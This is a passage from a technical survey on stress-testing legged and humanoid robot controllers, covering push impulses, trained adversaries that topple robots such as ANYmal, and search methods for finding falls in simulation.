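if the support point stays where it is. When $t$ is much shorter than $1/\omega$, which is 0.27 seconds for a centre of mass at 0.7 m, this is nearly $J/(m\omega)$ and only the impulse matters. Over longer times the robot can respond, and the force decides whether it can hold its ground. A steady 25 newtons delivers 250 newton-seconds in ten seconds, but a 35 kg robot can balance it by shifting its support point 5 centimetres.

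### What a person, a door or a box can deliver

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements of straight punches by Olympic boxers as a comparison with human strength. The punches' effective momentum averaged 26.5 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of a 35 kg robot by 0.76 metres per second. A punch is a poor substitute for a shove, because a shove lasts longer and the person can keep pushing as the robot moves away.

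Mechanics gives rough values for other collisions. If a body of mass $m_1$ strikes a robot of mass $m_2$ at speed $v$, the impulse is

$$J = (1+e)\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v,$$

where $e$ is 0 if the two move on together and 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy. The table applies this formula to a free-standing 35 kg robot. The masses and speeds are illustrative, and the door counts with a third of its mass because it turns on hinges and strikes with its edge.

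| What hits the robot | Impulse (N·s) | Velocity change (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg door, edge moving at 1.5 m/s | 12–23 | 0.3–0.7 |
| 10 kg box moving sideways at 2 m/s | 16–31 | 0.4–0.9 |
| 75 kg person walking at 1.4 m/s | 33–67 | 1.0–1.9 |
| 75 kg person running at 3 m/s | 72–143 | 2.0–4.1 |

A push of 17.5 newton-seconds is therefore an everyday event. The runner could deliver 105 newton-seconds, but the door, the box and the walker could not. To deliver that much, someone standing still would have to push with 350 newtons, about half the weight of a 75 kg person, for 0.3 seconds, and their hands would have to reach 3 metres per second to stay in contact with the robot.

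A 10 kg box that falls 1 metre onto a robot lands with 44 newton-seconds of momentum, but that momentum points downwards and the legs pass much of it to the floor. Simulating the impact as a sideways jump in velocity would exaggerate the danger of tipping and ignore the sudden load on the knees.

### An adversary that pays for every disturbance

A tester can avoid choosing a limit in advance by asking for the cheapest disturbance that causes a failure. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, define this cost for a robot that starts in state $x_0$ and follows a fixed fallback controller:

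$$C(x_0) = \inf_{d}\int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt$$

The time $T$ is the moment of failure, and $\ell$ is the penalty on the disturbance at each instant. With $\ell = |d|$, the total penalty is the disturbance's cumulative size. With $\ell = \tfrac12 d^\top R\,d$, it is the cumulative weighted square, where the matrix $R$ sets the relative weights of different disturbances. If no disturbance can cause a failure, $C$ is infinite. If $C(x_0)$ is at least $D$, no disturbance with a total penalty below $D$ can make the robot fail from $x_0$. A limit on the total penalty still allows short peaks of any size, whereas a conventional cap on size at each instant would either forbid them or, if set high enough to include them, allow them to last forever.

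The team first trains an adversary to cause failure at the lowest cost. They then train the fallback controller to stay in states where causing failure has a high cost, and retrain the adversary against the finished fallback. Doing nothing has zero cost, so the adversary could stop attacking. The researchers therefore add randomness to its choices so that it keeps trying disturbances. The safety proofs apply to the exact value of $C$, which the networks only approximate. An imperfect search tends to overstate robustness, because the cost of every failure it finds is at or above the true minimum.

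So and colleagues tested the method on collisions, not falls. In simulation, they used a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, a wheeled robot crossing a crowd of five faster agents, and six vehicles swapping places while their motors responded late. In the crowd test, a competing method collided too often when trained with a small cap and became too cautious to make progress when trained with a large one. The only legged robot was a Unitree Go2 quadruped, which had to avoid a small drone that turned towards it unexpectedly. The method treated the Go2 as a point with a heading and did not model its legs or balance.

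The definition could also apply to falls. The frozen whole-body controller would replace the fallback, a fall would count as the failure, and each disturbance would be measured by the size of the push. $C$ would then be the smallest impulse, in newton-seconds, that topples the robot when applied at a given moment in its stride. Computing it for a humanoid with 29 joints would require a much harder search than any So and colleagues carried out.

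### Training ranges as hidden budgets

Most papers on humanoid control don't state which disturbances the robot should withstand, but their training ranges show which ones the designers had in mind. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid called PM-01 to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. During training, they changed its velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second at intervals of up to 5 seconds. They also applied forces of up to 25 newtons and torques of up to 10 newton-metres to the torso, and varied the torso's mass from 2 kg below its normal value to 5 kg above. The real robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials. This result provides little evidence of how it would handle heavier loads or harder pushes, which its training did not include.

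Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDOFF*, trained a policy for the Unitree G1 with velocity jumps of the same size, up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis, every 1 to 3 seconds. In simulation, all versions of the policy stayed upright when the team multiplied the pushes by four. At six times the training size, or up to 3 metres per second per axis, the versions differed:

| Version of the policy | Upright at six times the training push |
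|---|---|
| Basic version | 41% |
| With added balance rewards | 55% |
| With training in getting up | 74% |
| With both | 95% |
| Trained on pushes six times as large | 66% |

Practising with the larger pushes helped less than combining balance rewards with training in getting up. It also shortened training episodes by 47% and raised the error in following commanded speeds by 14%. Part of the other versions' advantage may come from getting up after a fall, if a robot that does so counts as upright.

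The factor of six scales the team's own training push and is not tied to anything that might hit a robot. On a 35 kg robot, the upper limit is 105 newton-seconds along one axis and 148 diagonally, about the most the running person in the table delivers. But the pushes are drawn at random, so most are weaker and few arrive at the worst moment.

### Hitting a real robot

Researchers have tested legged robots with kicks, hockey sticks, ropes and swinging balls, none of which produces exactly the same disturbance twice. In their 2023 study, Weng and colleagues used a linear impactor, a compressed-air ram normally used in car-crash and helmet research. Its moving part weighed 6.4 kg and struck at a height of 99 centimetres. At speeds between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, it stayed within 0.1 metres per second of the set speed.

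The team tested Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, as it walked in place under three controllers. They struck it from the front 36 times in total, raising the air pressure step by step, and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. Foam protected the robot, and a loose line to an overhead rail kept it from hitting the ground. The team used both the operator's judgment and the recorded motion to decide what counted as a fall.

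The researchers argue that testers should specify the ram's momentum rather than its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. The ram slowed faster against Digit under Agility's controller than under one of the university's controllers, so the same blow produced different forces. Simulated pushes avoid this problem by prescribing the force, but they often keep pointing in the same direction even as the robot turns away, unlike a real impact.

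According to the study, the statistically best controller withstood 26.4 newton-seconds, almost exactly the boxers' average. Yet the largest single blow Digit reportedly survived, 27.1 newton-seconds at 4.23 metres per second, came under Agility's controller. Under that controller, it also fell after a slower blow, at 3.89 metres per second. Under a third controller, it recovered from a blow at 3.214 metres per second and fell after one at 3.216. That difference is far smaller than the machine's error, so something other than speed must have decided the outcome.

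The team recorded the phase of the stride at each blow but did not control it, and considers it unfair to force a robot to take a blow at one particular moment. This is reasonable for comparing average performance, but an adversarial test has to search over the moment of impact. The study's 36 blows, spread over three controllers and several phases, are too few to show when a robot is most vulnerable.

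Standardization has not got far. In June 2023, the standards organization ASTM International opened a project called *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) because no standard existed. Bowen Weng, who led the impactor study and is the project's technical contact, told ASTM (2023) that the main aim was to make robots safe enough to interact with people in commercial and industrial settings. ASTM also set up a subcommittee for four-legged, two-legged and humanoid robots, with Weng as chair. The subcommittee's page, *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, lists this one proposal and no active standard. ISO 25785-1, a separate project, concerns the safety of robots that must balance actively and does not set out a procedure for push tests.

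### When is one test harder than another?

The size of the forces alone doesn't determine how hard a test is. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), earlier work from the same group, a robot survived a 40-newton push along its walking direction combined with 25 newtons from the left in all 100 trials. It fell in 5 of 10 trials when the 25 newtons came from the right.

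In their paper on the comparability of adversarial tests, Weng and colleagues simulated the two-legged robot Cassie under a learned controller and applied a constant force for one second out of every two. While slowing down at 0.2 metres per second, Cassie withstood 20 newtons from one side but fell under 10 newtons from the same side.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the same paper's driving experiment, a trained adversary caused the most collisions overall, but in one situation it cut in too early and the tested car stopped in time. In that situation, a simpler, hand-written strategy waited longer and caused a crash.

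The researchers therefore compare the sets of starting states from which the robot stays safe. If $\Phi_1$ is the safe set under the first test and $\Phi_2$ the safe set under the second, the first test is more aggressive when

$$\Phi_1 \subset \Phi_2.$$

Every state that is safe under the harder of two tests is also safe under the easier one. If some states are safe only under the first test and others only under the second, neither test is harder, and a robot has to pass both.

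Sampling can establish such a set only approximately. The tester draws starting states at random from a candidate set and checks that the robot neither falls nor leaves the set. To conclude with confidence $1-\beta$ that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of starts leads out of it, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

successful runs in a row. For one start in 1,000 and 99.99% confidence, that is 9,206 runs. The Cassie study kept this manageable by describing the robot's state with only its forward speed and whether it was speeding up, slowing down or walking steadily. A humanoid's full state includes the position and speed of every joint, and the number of regions to check grows exponentially with each added quantity.

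### Expert judgement or field data

Shi and colleagues based their limits on experience with robots in the field and checked one of them, a 3° limit on orientation error, against motion-capture data. Ongan and colleagues tuned their battery model until it reproduced the voltages logged during real jumps. Their push of 0.5 metres per second, however, looks more like a convention than a measurement, because Yang and colleagues use the same round number.

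The argument for using judgement is that engineers can include disturbances before they appear in any log. Operators keep new robots away from crowds, stairs and careless drivers, so early logs contain few of the disturbances these cause. Even if robots work 1,000 hours without a push above 70 newton-seconds, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet could receive 300 such pushes in 100,000 hours. Logs are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers change their methods once they learn what works.

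Basing the limits on measured disturbances helps prevent people from choosing limits that favor their own controller. The people who set the limits often also built the controller, and a small reduction in the largest permitted push can turn a failure into a pass. Measurements also capture details that a designer may not think of, such as how fast a shove builds up or whether sensor errors grow just as the robot stumbles. Any estimate of how often the robot will fall in service also needs such data.

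Mechanics can settle much of the disagreement about the size of a single push, since the mass and speed of whatever might hit the robot bound the impulse. A least-effort search reports the smallest push that causes a fall, which a warehouse operator can compare with conditions there. But when the adversary can combine pushes with sensor errors, someone has to decide how many newtons to treat as equal to one degree of error. If one degree equals only a few newtons, the search will find falls caused by the sensors, and if it equals many, falls caused by pushes. Field data could set this conversion by treating disturbances that occur equally often as equal.

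## How does a trained adversary find a fall that random tests miss?

In July 2024, Shi and colleagues presented an approach that later learned attacks on walking robots followed. They trained a neural network to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall while it ran controllers that were no longer learning, then tested the attack on the real robot. Earlier tests of legged robots mostly used fixed pushes. One exception used evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most damaging candidates, to find harmful joint torques, but only on a simplified simulated robot called "Ant".

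### What the adversary receives and what it puts out

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, with the frozen controller as part of its environment. It receives the same measurements as the controller, fifty times a second. A simple controller receives 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the trunk's velocity, the joint positions and speeds, and the previous joint targets. A stronger controller receives 341, including 208 height measurements of the ground, a short history of the joints, and 13 numbers that describe the phase of the stride.

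A trained adversary chooses each disturbance, such as the two horizontal components of a push, based on the robot's current state. It can therefore wait while the robot is stable, push when the robot is unstable, and push again before the robot recovers. A random test pushes at the same rate whether or not the last push had any effect.

### A reward for causing falls

At each step the adversary of Shi and colleagues receives the reward

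$$r_t = -\mathbf{1}\{\text{not failed}\} + c_1\,g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_3\sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}}-1\Big).$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step the robot survives. A fall or a trunk collision counts as failure. The second term rewards tilt, measured by $g_z$, the component of gravity along the trunk's vertical axis, which is −1 when the robot stands and rises towards 1 as it rolls onto its back. The third rewards shaking, measured by the speeds $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ at which the trunk rolls and pitches. The fourth rewards joint torques $\tau_j$ above a soft limit. The last three terms give the adversary feedback on whether an attack is working long before the robot falls.

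For an adversary aimed at falls, the team set the weights to $c_1 = 0.1$ for tilt, $c_2 = 0.05$ for shaking and $c_3 = 5$ for joint overload. Leaning from upright to 30 degrees adds 0.013 points per step to the adversary's score, rolling at 2 radians per second adds 0.2, and a single joint 10% over its limit adds 0.5. If the joints together exceed their limits by more than about 22%, the adversary gains points while the robot still stands, and a fall would end those gains. When the team raised $c_3$ to 20 and dropped the tilt and shaking terms, the adversary did learn to overload a knee motor. With the survival penalty alone, it made the trunk hit a front leg, which also counts as failure.

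The researchers removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered:

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Caused falls |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | Yes |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Without torque | 720 | Yes |
| Without the survival penalty | 280 | No |
| Controller's own reward, negated | 320 | No |

The extra terms cut the training needed to about a third, but the adversary still succeeded with either group removed. It failed without the survival penalty, probably because it could then get more reward by shaking a standing robot than by ending the episode.

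The last row, negating the controller's reward, is the most instructive because it is the conventional choice in adversarial training. It makes the problem a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. But a walking controller is rewarded mostly for following the commanded speed without wasting effort, so the adversary learned to disrupt the robot's speed and increase its torques. If a badly disturbed robot scores −0.5 at each step, the adversary gains 250 points when the robot staggers on for another ten seconds, but nothing more when it falls. A fall would benefit the adversary only if bad walking still scored above zero, so the result depends on how the controller's reward is designed.

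Zhang and colleagues also avoided a pure zero-sum game in their work on the Unitree G1. Their adversary earns points for causing a fall, tilt, fast rotation and vertical movement of the trunk, and for lowering the controller's expected reward.

### Why unsmoothed attacks jump between extremes

Engineers call an unsmoothed adversary's jumps between its two limits bang-bang control, and the pendulum model explains them. A force $F(t)$ on the trunk shifts the capture point at time $T$ by

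$$\delta\xi(T) = \frac{1}{m\omega}\int_0^T e^{\omega(T-t)}F(t)\,dt.$$

The shift grows in proportion to the force, so the adversary does best by pushing at full strength. When the more harmful direction changes, for instance because the robot is now standing on different legs, the best force jumps from one limit to the other.

Shi and colleagues trained adversaries with and without their smoothness penalty, which made the attacks more realistic. Both kinds of adversary could make the robot fall in simulation.

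### Pushes on a simple controller

The first experiment used the open-source controller of Rudin and colleagues, which controls walking without visual input about the ground. The robot walked forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The adversary could push the trunk with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, but at first only to one side.

For comparison, four standard tests used the same force range as the adversary. The first held a random force constant, the second drew a new random force every two seconds, the third did the same but at full strength, and the fourth gave a random blow lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the adversary succeeded every time. Zero falls in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so the standard tests don't rule out that random pushes could topple this controller.

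The adversary had two advantages that the comparison does not separate. It reacted to the robot, and it could change its force 50 times a second, while none of the standard tests changed direction more than once in two seconds. Fast random changes alone would achieve little, because they mostly cancel out. At 100 newtons, each 0.02-second push delivers 2 newton-seconds. Fifty pushes in one direction add up to 100 newton-seconds, but with randomly chosen signs they typically leave only about 14. To measure the value of reacting, a tester could replay the adversary's recorded pushes against a robot that starts at another point in its stride. The study did not include that control.

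The team trained another controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This controller withstood larger forces than a version trained without random forces, but an adversary limited to the same 100 newtons still made it fall.

### Three channels against a competition controller

The second target was much harder. Miki and colleagues had developed the controller for caves and snowy mountains, and the team CERBERUS used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American government contest for robots that explore underground. It measures the ground ahead, has a memory of recent steps and rarely fails in the field. The adversary could attack it through three channels:

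| Channel | Limit | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | A careless or hostile operator |
| Estimated orientation | 3° of error about each axis | Errors in the robot's estimate of its own posture |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

For a 50 kg robot, 15 newtons is about 3% of its weight. The researchers did not disturb the joint-angle sensors because modern ones have negligible errors.

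No adversary with a single channel made the robot fall, but adversaries with any two channels did, and so did one with all three. This was partly to be expected, because an adversary with two channels can leave one unused, so its worst attack is at least as bad as the worst attack with one. Each channel also kept its full range, which made the total disturbance larger. The search still succeeded in the larger space. The three ranges each appeared safe alone but were unsafe in pairs, so a tester who checked pushes, sensors and commands separately would have passed this controller.

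The study does not trace how the channels work together. A sideways command may set the body moving, and a wrong orientation may then make the controller misplace the next foot.

The team attacked the real robot on flat ground using only commands and orientation errors, because nobody can exactly reproduce a simulated force on a moving foot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, though the team stopped the hardware run just before the robot hit the floor to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot kept walking in both.

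This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is in the controller and not an artefact of the simulator. The threshold between 2° and 3° is less certain because the milder attack was a scaled-down copy of the stronger one. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that works.

Motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor showed real orientation errors of almost 3°, so the size of the attack is realistic. The measurements don't show how often errors of that size coincide with the wrong commands in the wrong order.

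In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot, steered it to the edge and made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked immediately.

### People against the trained adversary

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, so Shi and colleagues held a contest in which 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple a simulated robot running the simple controller. The volunteers could use joysticks to push the trunk with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to override the sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three made the robot fall.

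To make the comparison fairer, the team trained an adversary that received no joint measurements and acted only five times a second.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall (s) | Average roll speed in the fall (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 | 1.77 |
| Second | 5.8 | 1.53 |
| Third | 11.5 | 2.80 |
| Trained adversary | 1.38 | 5.04 |

The adversary needed about seven actions to make the robot fall. Its success at this slow rate suggests that fast switching was not essential in the first experiment, although in this experiment the adversary could change the robot's commands as well as push it.

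The contest still favoured the adversary despite the handicaps. It had practised against the same controller, while the volunteers had five minutes with it. All their attempts together lasted at most 500 minutes, which a simulator running 4,096 robots in parallel covers in about seven seconds of simulated time. The volunteers judged the robot's motion from a screen, while the adversary received exact values for the trunk's speed and tilt. The researchers also describe the adversary's falls as more damaging, but a faster roll is only a rough sign of damage, which depends on which part of the robot hits the ground and how hard.

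The contest counts against the common habit of calling a robot robust after a few colleagues have shoved it for some minutes. It provides little evidence about experts who have days to study a controller, replay its near-falls and write their own attack programs.

### What a failed attack is worth

Shi and colleagues then trained the competition controller further, with a 5% chance that the learned adversary would replace the random disturbances. New adversaries failed to make the retrained controller fall, either in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. In simulation, the controller's error in following commands changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second.

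After the simple controller had practised against pushes to one side, a new adversary that could push both ways toppled it again, mainly by pushing it to the other side, a weakness that replaying the old attacks would have missed.

Still, a failed re-attack shows only that this adversary, with this reward and this much training, found nothing. In the reward comparison, the adversary with the conventional negated reward settled after 320 rounds without causing a fall, while another adversary within the same limits succeeded. A team that had tried only the conventional reward would have reported a robust controller. Shi and colleagues also say that each training run tends to settle on one strategy, and they do not guarantee that the method finds every weakness.

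A failed search is more reassuring if such searches usually find weaknesses that exist. Suppose a controller has a 50% chance of having a weakness within the limits, and a training run finds an existing weakness half the time. One failed run lowers the chance of a weakness from 50% to 33%. Five failed runs lower it to 3% if each has an independent chance of finding the weakness, but runs with the same reward and inputs may all miss the same one. A tester learns more by varying the reward, the channels and the random starting weights, and by confirming that the same procedure can make a controller with a known flaw fall.

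The same caution applies when an adversary is used to measure robustness. Shi and colleagues compared three controllers by lowering the permitted force until each one withstood its adversary. The controller trained against attacks tolerated the largest forces, and the one trained without random pushes tolerated the smallest. As with a least-effort search, this method can overestimate the force a controller tolerates but not underestimate it, so part of a controller's lead could come from having faced a weaker adversary.

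### Later attacks on four-legged robots

Controllers that don't use neural networks can have such weaknesses too. In the same study, the team toppled a simulated Unitree A1 under model predictive control, which plans each movement from explicit equations of the robot's mechanics. They used the command and orientation channels, within the same limits as before.

Other groups have since trained attackers on simulated four-legged robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) altered the sensor readings of ANYmal and the Unitree Aliengo. Its attacker concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the steps. This fits the view that timing and the choice of sensor matter as well as the size of the error. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025)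 compared a trained attacker with uniform random noise and several methods that follow the controller's own gradients, all under the same limit on disturbances. The shared limit makes the random noise a cleaner baseline than a random force that changes every two seconds. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* also used learned pushes that depend on the robot's state, but used them to train the controller.

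In the ETH study, the adversary against the competition controller received the phase of the stride and could have timed its attacks by it, but no experiment varied the timing while holding everything else fixed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security risks, therefore overstates the result by citing it as a demonstration that attackers can systematically exploit weak phases of the gait.

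### Has anyone attacked a frozen humanoid?

In simulation, a trained adversary can use some disturbance channels to cause falls that random tests miss. *Keep on Going*, the 2026 version of Zhang, Cao and colleagues' work on the Unitree G1, tested controllers trained with domain randomization. The controllers succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances but in none under the learned attacker, although both kinds of disturbance had the same limits. As the robot moved from flat ground to stairs, the attacker did nothing until the robot was about to climb, then made it fall by altering only a few steps.

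The attack is stronger than ETH's in some respects and narrower in others. The attacker received the controller's inputs as well as information the controller lacked, such as the trunk's true speed. It could alter sensor readings, the map of the ground, joint targets, joint stiffness and torques, but it could not push the robot or issue hostile commands. The hardware trials compared how well differently trained controllers crossed slopes, stairs and loose ground. They did not apply the learned attack to the real G1, so there is no hardware counterpart to the 0% result like ETH's test at 3°.

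Most other evaluations of humanoids are still preset or mild. *HAFO* (2025) applied either a constant force or a one-second push to a simulated G1 from eight directions, and raised the force until the robot lost its balance. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), the tests included no outside disturbances and every controller completed all 1,024 motions without a fall, so only accuracy distinguished the controllers. *OneSteer* (2026) does search for failures, but it searches the movements a robot should perform rather than the disturbances it meets. It ranked 7,884 motion clips by how much the controller's plans for them varied, and 91% of the top 2% were real failures.

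None of these humanoid studies combines learned pushes with hostile commands against a frozen whole-body controller and then repeats the attack on the physical robot. Repeating it on a two-legged robot is harder than it was on ANYmal, because it needs an overhead line that can catch the robot without helping it balance. Many of the robot-control attacks that *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists instead target simulated benchmark agents or vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

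## Which search method finds falls with the least simulation?

Training an adversary to attack a controller well often takes millions of simulated steps. Other search methods need no training beforehand, and some need only a few hundred trials. Which method needs the least simulation depends largely on how many decisions make up an attack.

We can compare the methods on a small example. A robot takes two steps per second, its policy outputs an action 50 times per second, and a tester may push it once. The push can come from 8 directions, in 5 sizes, at any of the 25 policy outputs within a step, which gives 1,000 possible pushes. If the tester instead pushes once in each of ten successive steps, there are $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ possible sequences. Each trial lasts ten seconds, or 500 policy outputs. A trial's score is the largest distance between the capture point and the supporting foot,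 so a trial without a fall still yields information.

### Grid and random search

Grid search tries every combination. For a single push, that takes 1,000 trials, which a simulator with 4,096 parallel robots can run in one batch. But one trial per combination is too few, because legged robots don't always respond the same way. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, a robot told to speed up from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second fell in 3 of 10 trials. Running ten trials per combination takes only three batches, so grid search is enough for a single push. It also maps where the robot is weak, though it misses any weakness between grid points.

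Grids are also useful for comparing controllers. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports that its controller survived 77% of the disturbances in a grid, while a model-based controller survived 50%. Three separately trained copies of the new controller differed by about one percentage point, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

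Random search draws each trial independently. If a share $p$ of all possible attacks topples the robot, a 95% chance of finding one takes about $3/p$ trials, however many decisions an attack contains. If one push in 1,000 works, random search needs about 3,000 trials, three times as many as testing every push in a 1,000-push grid. If a fall requires all ten pushes in a sequence to come from the worst tenth of possible pushes, $p$ is $10^{-10}$ and random search needs about 30 billion trials.

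*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025), a tutorial on search without gradients, describes a simple improvement called greedy local search. It changes the best attack so far by a small random amount and keeps the change if the score improves. The search can get stuck at an attack that no small change improves, even if a quite different attack would topple the robot.

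### Evolutionary search

Differential evolution keeps a whole population of attacks and uses the differences between them to decide how far to move. In one common version, a new attack is

$$v = d_{\text{best}} + F\,(d_a - d_b),$$

where $d_{\text{best}}$ is the best attack so far, $d_a$ and $d_b$ are two random members of the population, and $F$ is a scaling factor. Suppose the best push comes from 90 degrees with 15 newton-seconds, 0.20 seconds into the step. The two random pushes differ by 20 degrees, 4 newton-seconds and −0.04 seconds. With $F = 0.75$, the new push comes from 105 degrees with 18 newton-seconds at 0.17 seconds. The method then mixes some of these numbers into an existing push, simulates the result and keeps whichever of the two scores higher. As the population gathers around one weakness, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

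CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws each generation of attacks from a normal distribution:

$$d \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal N(0, C)$$

After each generation, CMA-ES moves the mean $m$ towards the highest-scoring attacks and adjusts the overall spread $\sigma$ and the covariance matrix $C$, which records which numbers should change together. For example, a late push has to be harder than an early one to cause the same deviation, so CMA-ES can learn to vary time and size together. $C$ has 6 independent entries for one push with three numbers but 465 for ten pushes, which take many more trials to estimate.

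### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all trials so far. For any untried attack, the model predicts a score and an uncertainty. The next trial goes where the expected improvement is largest:

$$\text{EI}(d) = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ f(d) - f_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Here $f(d)$ is the uncertain score of attack $d$, and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far. An attack can rank highly because the model predicts a bad stumble or because no similar attack has been tried. *Debate2Create* (2025) used a typical set-up of 10 random trials followed by 70 guided ones to search for robot body shapes.

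This method needs so few trials that it suits experiments on real hardware. Its advantage shrinks in fast simulation, because a standard Gaussian process compares every trial with every other. For 100,000 trials, the table of comparisons has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. The usual models also assume that similar attacks have similar effects, which is false when a slightly later push catches the robot on its other foot.

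### Searching for many different falls

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of different failures. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, starts with a table in which each cell represents one kind of failure. For the push problem, the tester could distinguish 8 directions of falling, 2 supporting legs and 4 body parts that hit the floor first, which makes 64 cells. The algorithm alters an attack from the table, simulates it, and stores it in the cell that matches the outcome if that cell is empty or holds a weaker attack. A mild backward fall can therefore stay in the table even if the search has found many worse sideways falls.

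The tester has to decide in advance which differences matter, and filling many cells takes a lot of simulation. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) used 4 million simulated walks to find difficult ground for the two-legged robot Cassie by combining MAP-Elites with CMA-ES.

### Reinforcement learning

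The methods above normally return a fixed list of pushes. A network trained by reinforcement learning produces one push at a time, so it has the same three outputs whether the attack has one push or ten. Longer attacks are still harder to learn, because it is less clear which push caused the fall.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, warn that a single adversary trained by following gradients tends to get stuck in a local optimum. They propose using a group of adversaries instead. One of their theorems bounds how many randomly drawn, untrained adversaries a tester would need. If each has a 1% chance of being nearly as harmful as the best possible one, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one that is. For a network with thousands of weights, the chance per draw is likely to be far below 1%. They acknowledge that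 good adversaries are hard to sample this way, and they train the group's members.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure:

$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T}\ \prod_t p(d_t \mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to a fall at the end}$$

The probability of disturbance $d_t$ when the system is in state $s_t$ is $p(d_t \mid s_t)$. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) reward the searcher with the logarithm of this probability at each step, plus a bonus for a failure. If a run ends without a failure, the searcher receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure.

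Suppose pushes along one axis follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 newton-seconds. Compared with ten pushes of zero, one push of 20 newton-seconds and nine of zero lower the log-probability by 8, while ten pushes of 5 newton-seconds lower it by 5. If both sequences topple the robot, the search ranks the ten small pushes higher because they are about 20 times as likely under this distribution. The ranking could be wrong if real pushes follow a different one.

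The team used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch adds one disturbance. The algorithm mostly follows branches that have scored well, sometimes tries rarely visited ones, and completes each run with random disturbances. It doesn't need access to the system's internal state, because it controls the seeds of the simulator's random numbers and can return to any earlier point by replaying them. The search is less thorough when sequences are long. With the settings from one of the team's experiments, a branching point visited 1,000 times can have about 177 branches, an average of fewer than six visits each.

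The system under test was ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible collision. Given equal computing time on a laptop, tree search found more near-collisions in 100 simulated encounters as the time increased, while random simulation found none. These runs had at most 50 steps, whereas a walking policy produces 500 outputs in ten seconds. According to *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), later versions of the method replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning or other solvers.

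A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make only one of them fail. Across 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, and 39 that occurred only with the predecessor. A robot maker could use the same method to look for falls that a software update introduces.

### Gradients

A gradient gives the change in the score for a small change in each number of the attack. Without access to the simulator's equations, the tester has to vary the numbers one at a time, which takes 4 trials for one push and 31 for ten, not counting repeats to average out noise. A differentiable simulator computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, so the amount of computation hardly depends on how many numbers there are. This method requires the policy's weights and a simulator built for the purpose.

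Gradients are hard to use for finding falls because the score can jump when a foot lands or slips, and a derivative on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side. Also, in the pendulum model, an uncorrected deviation grows about 1,800-fold in two seconds, so the derivatives for early pushes can become very large. Esquerre-Pourtère's team cites KING, a gradient search for dangerous traffic situations, but no comparable search for legged robot falls has been found.

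| Method | What it needs from the controller | What it usually returns |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Outcome of each trial | Every failure on the grid |
| Random search | Outcome of each trial | A random sample of failures |
| Differential evolution, CMA-ES | A score for each trial | One failure and close variants |
| Bayesian optimization | A score for each trial | One failure after few trials |
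| MAP-Elites | A score and a description of the outcome | Many different failures |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually the robot's state during the trial | One strategy that reacts to the robot |
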